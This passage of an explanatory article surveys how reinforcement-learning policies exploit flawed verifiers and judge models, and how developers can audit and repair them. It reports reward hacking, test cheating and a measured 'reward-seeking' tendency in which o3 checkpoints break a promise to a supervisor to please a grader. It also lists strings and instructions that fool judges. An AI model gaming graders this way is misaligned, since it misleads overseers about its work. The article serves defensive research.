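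Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%, averaged over ten runs that differed widely. With GRPO, the contrast was much clearer. The share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that nothing learned on one problem could carry over to another, it no longer mattered how many problems shared a wrong answer.

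Fixing the verifier's shared flaw led to an accuracy of 98.7%, while fixing the scattered ones led to 90.9%, even though both repairs removed the same number of errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. A developer with limited time should therefore first fix the flaw that a policy can exploit on the most questions, even if other flaws cause just as many errors.

The model is tiny, and the researchers taught it the wrong answers beforehand instead of letting it find them. They suggest that shared flaws could explain why weak code tests did no measurable harm in Zhang's study while an editable test file did a lot of harm in Khalifa and colleagues' work, but they haven't tested this on a language model.

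Mixing four domains may offer less protection than the formula suggests. Suppose the science judge accepts an empty answer on 80% of questions, mathematics checkers and code tests always reject it, and science makes up a quarter of the mixture. The empty answer then succeeds on only 20% of all questions. But a policy can easily distinguish a science question from a programming task, so rejections on programming tasks may do little to discourage empty answers to science questions.

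### Does training teach a model to seek reward?

Besides learning to output a particular string, a policy could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

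The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it, for an early and a late checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

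| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on the grader's perceived preferences. The model's tendency to side with the grader on matters such as coding style also rose during the run, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied between them. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

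Learning to cheat on tests had a similar effect in another model, gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 points in a version trained to cheat. This suggests that learning to exploit one faulty verifier may also make a policy more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

These measurements compare earlier and later points in training, not narrow and varied training, so the claim that variety itself encourages reward-seeking is so far a prediction. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow in future models, partly because following the grader scores well in many environments.

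*Physics of RL* makes the prediction more specific with a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be. The logic is similar to that of the shared flaw. Code and science questions don't reinforce a trick that works only in mathematics, but questions in all three subjects can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward.

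If this is right, training on four domains with four kinds of verifier could encourage reward-seeking more than training on mathematics alone. Repairing a judge would then block one trick but leave the policy's tendency to find others.

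## Testing a judge before training and auditing it during the run

After developers fix one flaw in a judge, the policy can still learn to exploit any others. Developers therefore need to measure the judge's errors on the policy's own answers, both before training and during the run.

### Labelling the policy's own answers

A judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Developers should therefore test a judge on rollouts from the model they are about to train, and measure its error rates separately for each domain and level of difficulty.

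Suppose a judge has read 2,000 science rollouts, accepting 300 and rejecting 1,700. People then label 100 answers from each group without seeing the verdicts:

| Judge's verdict | Rollouts | Labelled | Right among those labelled | Estimated right in total | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 100 | 80 | 240 | 60 |
| Rejected | 1,700 | 100 | 4 | 68 | 1,632 |

The estimated recall is 240 / 308, or 78%, and the false-positive rate is 60 / 1,692, or 3.5%. Without scaling up the labelled answers, recall would be 80 / 84, or 95%, and the false-positive rate would be 20 / 116, or 17%. Both figures would be badly wrong because rejected answers make up too small a share of the sample. The recall estimate is also uncertain, since four right answers in a sample of 100 rejected answers are compatible with a true share between about 1% and 10%, which puts recall anywhere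 from 59% to 93%. Labelling more of the rejected answers would narrow this range.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example of such an audit in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained a small Qwen model to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by dropping one condition from a true theorem. The model writes its counterexample as a line of Python, and a program specific to that statement checks that the example meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these programs, so the team needed to know whether they worked.

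The researchers audited the programs' verdicts instead of their code, because only the verdicts affect the reward and the code uses shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but may work on the answers that occur. One researcher judged 177 counterexamples from different training runs and agreed with the programs on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. The team traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty program.

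Two of the 101 accepted answers (about 2%) were wrong. This figure is 1 minus the precision, not the false-positive rate. The audit would be stronger with a second annotator from outside the team, to measure how often people disagree about the same answer.

### Why the share of right answers matters

A judge's precision depends on how often the policy is right. If p is the share of right answers and FP is the false-positive rate, then

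precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FP)

With a recall of 0.9, this gives:

| Share of answers that are right | Precision if FP is 10% | Precision if FP is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

If 90% of a judge's rewards go to right answers when half the answers are right, only 32% do when one answer in twenty is right. To restore 90% precision on those hard questions, the judge's false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

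An average over a whole dataset can hide this problem. If the policy solves half the questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the judge's overall precision is still 90%. But its precision on the hard half is 32%, and 95% of its false positives occur there.

### Probing with answers that should fail

Ordinary rollouts may contain few examples of the tricks that a policy later learns, so developers should also test the judge on answers they know deserve no reward. These include blank answers, punctuation alone, stock openings, truncated solutions, claims that the answer is correct, and instructions addressed to the judge. Answers that list several candidates, including the right one, are also worth testing.

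Testing a judge takes more than a fixed list of probes. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that searched a judge's own likely outputs for strings that would flip its verdict. These strings pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This result is an upper bound, since a policy might never write such strings. More realistic strings succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time against Llama-based judges and at most 23% of the time against Qwen- and Gemma-based judges.

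Fuzzing automates this kind of testing by altering answers systematically and recording which ones a verifier accepts. Ray runs a lenient and a strict verifier on the same altered answers, so that their disagreements show where to look:

| Lenient verifier | Strict verifier | What a developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Whether the lenient one made a false positive or the strict one a false negative |
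| Rejects | Accepts | Whether one of them has misread the answer |
| Accepts | Accepts | A sample, for flaws that both share |
| Rejects | Rejects | A sample, for right answers that both miss |

For tool use, Ray tested 500 wrong tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. The most lenient checker only made sure that the required fields were present. Adding one check at a time reduced the number of wrong calls it accepted:

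| Check | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool's name is right | 374 |
| The values in the fields are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| There is no other text around the call | 0 |

A simple search could find the flaws in the lenient verifiers using only the reward. It chose answers from a fixed set of templates and, within two attempts, found a wrong answer that earned a reward in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. Ray had put obvious flaws in these verifiers, so real verifiers should take longer to exploit.

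A verifier can also appear safe when it rejects wrong answers only because it can't parse them. One open-source validator rejected all 80 wrong tool calls that Ray gave it, but it had parsed none of them. Every test set therefore needs right answers too, and testers should count unparsed answers separately.

The strict version of a judge model can be the same judge with a more demanding prompt. In mathematics, it can also be the same judge with the question left out of its prompt.

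### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks help narrow the choice of judge. Two are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan and colleagues (2025) contains 1,000 questions from 41 sources, split equally among numeric, expression, multiple-choice and free-text answers. Each question has a reference answer, one right response and one wrong one. At least two people labelled every response, and a third settled disagreements.

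The researchers built a harder set from about 1.45 million responses by open models. Five strong judges read them, and the team kept cases on which they had split three to two. After human labelling, this set, VerifyBench-Hard, had 291 right and 709 wrong responses. Accuracy on the two sets was:

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
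| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| xVerify, 3B | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

The first row shows the accuracy of a judge that always says no, which follows from the mix of labels. On the hard set, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B are barely more accurate than that, and Llama-3.3-70B is much less accurate. However, the comparison is unfair to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, because they were two of the five judges used to select the hard set, and at most three of those five can have been right about any response.

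Half of the responses in the main set are right, so a judge's score on it is a poor guide to its reliability on hard training questions, where fewer responses are right. If one answer in twenty is right and gpt-oss-120b misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate, only about 55% of the answers it rewards would be right.

A judge's accuracy on each type of answer is more useful than its average. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical responses overall, but 87.1% of those with several values, which may appear in any order, and 78.1% of equations. Judges also depend on the reference answer. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% without it.

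The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers gave judges either complete responses or extracted answers, and had them produce either short or long outputs. The best specialised judge reached 96.48% in chemistry, but specialised judges tended to reject right answers. General models accepted more right answers, but their accuracy was less stable. Results depended heavily on the form of the input, so a developer should test a judge with exactly the input it will receive in training.

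Liu and colleagues made a third benchmark, VerifierBench, from disputed responses that people had labelled during the development of CompassVerifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the disputed responses were wrong, which suggests that judges err by accepting wrong responses. Like VerifyBench-Hard, VerifierBench separates good judges from weak ones but overstates how often judges err on ordinary rollouts.

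### How well scores predict training

Yan and colleagues also tested whether verifiers with better scores produce better policies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a different verifier in each run. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judge models with at most 81% accuracy on VerifyBench left the policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it.

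These thresholds are based on only four judges, two on each side, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between 81% and 92%. The thresholds also don't apply to rule-based verifiers. Math-Verify scores only 67% on VerifyBench, yet training with it greatly improved Huang and colleagues' policy. Its low score comes mainly from multiple-choice and free-text answers, and its errors are mostly false negatives.

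Above a certain level, a more accurate judge may improve the trained policy only slightly. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on test sets, but Gupta and Joshi report that training with it instead improved the policy by only 0.8 points. They also report that policies learned to put their answers in boxes, which Math-Verify can read. This probably removed many of the false negatives that a fixed test set would count. Training rewards a policy for avoiding a judge's false negatives and for exploiting its false positives, so accuracy on fixed answers can understate how well a strict verifier works in training and overstate how well a lenient one does.

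### Finding out which bad answers a verifier prefers

Overall error rates also don't show which kinds of wrong answer a judge accepts. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed an audit to measure this before training. They used access rules, programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A 4B model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, software could work out the true reasons and score every explanation exactly.

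For 60 requests, the researchers generated explanations with known faults, such as missing reasons or padding with irrelevant ones. They then calculated two quantities for each verifier:

- The selection error is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.
- The sign of the gap shows whether the verifier scores explanations too high on average, which makes it optimistic, or too low.

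Then they trained the model with each verifier. Its true score was 0.731 before this training:

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Verifier's score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Coverage of the true reasons, ignoring extra ones | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
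| Only the decision itself | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two verifiers in the middle rows score answers too high because they don't penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to add more of them. In one case it named eight features when only three mattered. The verifier in the last row gave every rollout the same reward in 137 of 150 steps, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

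The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size. In ten further runs with the verifier in the second row, the policy always performed worse than the one trained on exact rewards, but by varying amounts. Rewards from a judge model did no harm in this setting.

For a right-or-wrong judge, the selection error is half the sum of the two error rates, or (1 − J) / 2, so it adds no information beyond J. Grouping the probes by fault is the useful part of the method, because a judge with a low average error rate may still accept nearly every answer with one particular fault.

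### Scoring fresh rollouts during the run

Once training begins, the developer can take a few hundred questions at each checkpoint, generate new rollouts, and have both the judge and an oracle score them. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o as the oracle. Egashira and colleagues instead scored the 256 rollouts that each training step had already produced, so they didn't need to generate more. They used each question only once, so the model couldn't have memorised its answer.

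The average judge reward minus the average oracle reward equals the share of rollouts wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. If the judge wrongly accepts 6% of rollouts and wrongly rejects another 6%, the two averages are equal. Developers should therefore track both kinds of error as well as the difference between the averages.

The audit also has to be large enough. If n accepted answers contain no errors, the true share of wrong answers among all accepted ones could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This is roughly 3 / n:

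| Accepted answers checked, with no errors found | Wrong answers could still make up |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% of acceptances |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Zouak and colleagues found two errors among 101 acceptances, so by the same standard, the true error rate among acceptances could be as high as about 6%.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, so each answer should come from a different question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on rollouts for the same question. If a judge's errors are as strongly correlated, 64 rollouts for eight questions provide only about as much information as 14 answers to different questions.

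Audits also have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues' tolerant checker failed within about 50 steps, so an audit every 100 steps would have come too late.

### Cheaper warning signs

Some measurements need no oracle and can be taken at every training step. Response length and distance from the starting model both showed warning signs in Zhao and colleagues' failed run. Counting identical answers to unrelated questions would also have revealed the failure.

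None of these signs is reliable on its own. In Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features while their word count stayed normal. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, as a sign that training is going well. Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong.

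Held-out accuracy is better evidence if a verifier not used in training grades the answers. The held-out test should also include tasks that differ from the training questions. Zouak and colleagues compared a policy rewarded for the outcome alone with one that also received partial credit. Both could disprove half of the new false statements. But when shown true theorems, the policy trained on the outcome alone recognised 65% as true, and the other only 34%. A test limited to the training task would not have revealed this difference.

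### When the oracle is wrong too

An oracle may share the judge's weaknesses, especially if it is another language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, a panel of nine leading judges was worth only about two independent votes because their errors were so closely correlated. Policies have also learned to write text that fools both the training judge and the stronger judge used as a check.

A developer can reduce this risk by using an oracle that works differently from the judge, such as a symbolic checker, hidden tests or human experts. People should also label some of the answers that both the judge and the oracle accept, because comparing the two verdicts won't reveal cases where both are wrong.

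### What to do when the two rewards part

If the judge's reward keeps rising while the oracle's stalls or falls, more training will probably make the problem worse. A developer can respond in this order:

1. Stop the run and collect the answers that the judge accepts and the oracle rejects. People should read a sample, since some of these may be the oracle's mistakes.
2. Search earlier rollouts for the same trick and return to a checkpoint from before it spread. The last checkpoint with good accuracy may be too late, because the trick can already be common by then.
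3. Repair the judge, starting with the flaw that works on the most questions.
4. Test the repaired judge on the collected failures, on new probes and on right answers. A repair can easily create false negatives, as Rajan's model-written code tests did.
5. Resume training, with more frequent audits at first.

Another option is to use the oracle for some of the training rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this with their faulty checkers. With an oracle reward every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took an oracle reward every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. An oracle that is too expensive to use at every step is probably too expensive to use at half of them, so repairing the judge is usually the better choice.

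### Using a limited number of oracle verdicts

A developer can save oracle calls by checking only some of the accepted answers. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers to check and what reward to give the false positives the oracle finds.

Suppose the judge accepts one of eight answers in a group, and the oracle finds that it is wrong:

| Reward for the caught answer | Its advantage | Advantage of the other seven |
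|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Correcting the reward to 0 leaves eight equal rewards, so the group produces no update and the trick is not penalized. A reward of −1 exactly reverses the original update. Groups with few accepted answers are also the best to check first, because a false positive gets its largest advantage there.

The researchers tested this on programming problems where the policy could supply its own test function. At the start, about 24% of rollouts passed by cheating. Each step had enough oracle calls to check about a third of the accepted answers. When the researchers started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, cheating fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of rollouts were still cheating late in training.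 Starting with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers also took about half as many oracle calls, because the number of accepted answers fell as cheating disappeared.

In the other environment, Countdown-Code, the method performed about as well as checking every accepted answer, while using 28% of the oracle calls. Random checks with proportionally larger penalties also suppressed cheating there. They match a full audit on average, but their updates were noisier, and the trained policies were 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on new problems.

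In both environments, the oracle was a program that could reliably detect the cheating. If an oracle sometimes rejected right answers, a reward of −1 would punish good work more harshly than an ordinary false negative does.

Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction changes the update instead of the reward. Let g be the gradient that raises the judge's acceptance rate, and let h be the gradient that makes the wrong answers found by audits more likely. Simply subtracting h could also make right answers less likely, because the same weights produce both. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g:

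update = g − λ × (h − (g · h / |g|²) g)

λ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining part of h is at right angles to g, so acceptance rises as fast as before. If the judge never rejects a right answer, right answers then rise by as much as accepted wrong answers fall.

Suppose g = (2, 0), h = (1, 1) and λ = 3, and the audits have found every kind of accepted error. Without the correction, a small step raises the acceptance rate by 4 units, 2 from right answers and 2 from wrong ones. The corrected update, (2, −3), also raises acceptance by 4 units, but accepted right answers rise by 5 and accepted wrong answers fall by 1.

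In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, almost no answers were right after training with ordinary GRPO. With this correction, 97.2% were right when every acceptance was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of acceptances were audited. The model had only half a billion parameters and the cheating took one simple form, so a judge with many different flaws would probably need more audits.

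### What to report

Other researchers can assess a judge only if its developers publish these measurements. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard, which includes the following for rewards with reference answers:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | The exact model or software version, how it extracts answers, how many it can read, and any limit on its output |
| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, results of adversarial probes, and the share of unreadable verdicts |
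| Training | Oracle rewards alongside training rewards, the best and final checkpoints, results for one and several attempts, and variation between runs |
| Evaluation | The grader used for the final tests, more than one model family, baselines with random and format-only rewards, and benchmarks newer than the model |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers, and the verdicts and code themselves |

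The GLM-5 report falls well short of this standard. Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint is especially important for judge models, because the best checkpoint may come from just before a collapse. Publishing the judge's verdicts lets other researchers relabel a sample later with a better oracle.
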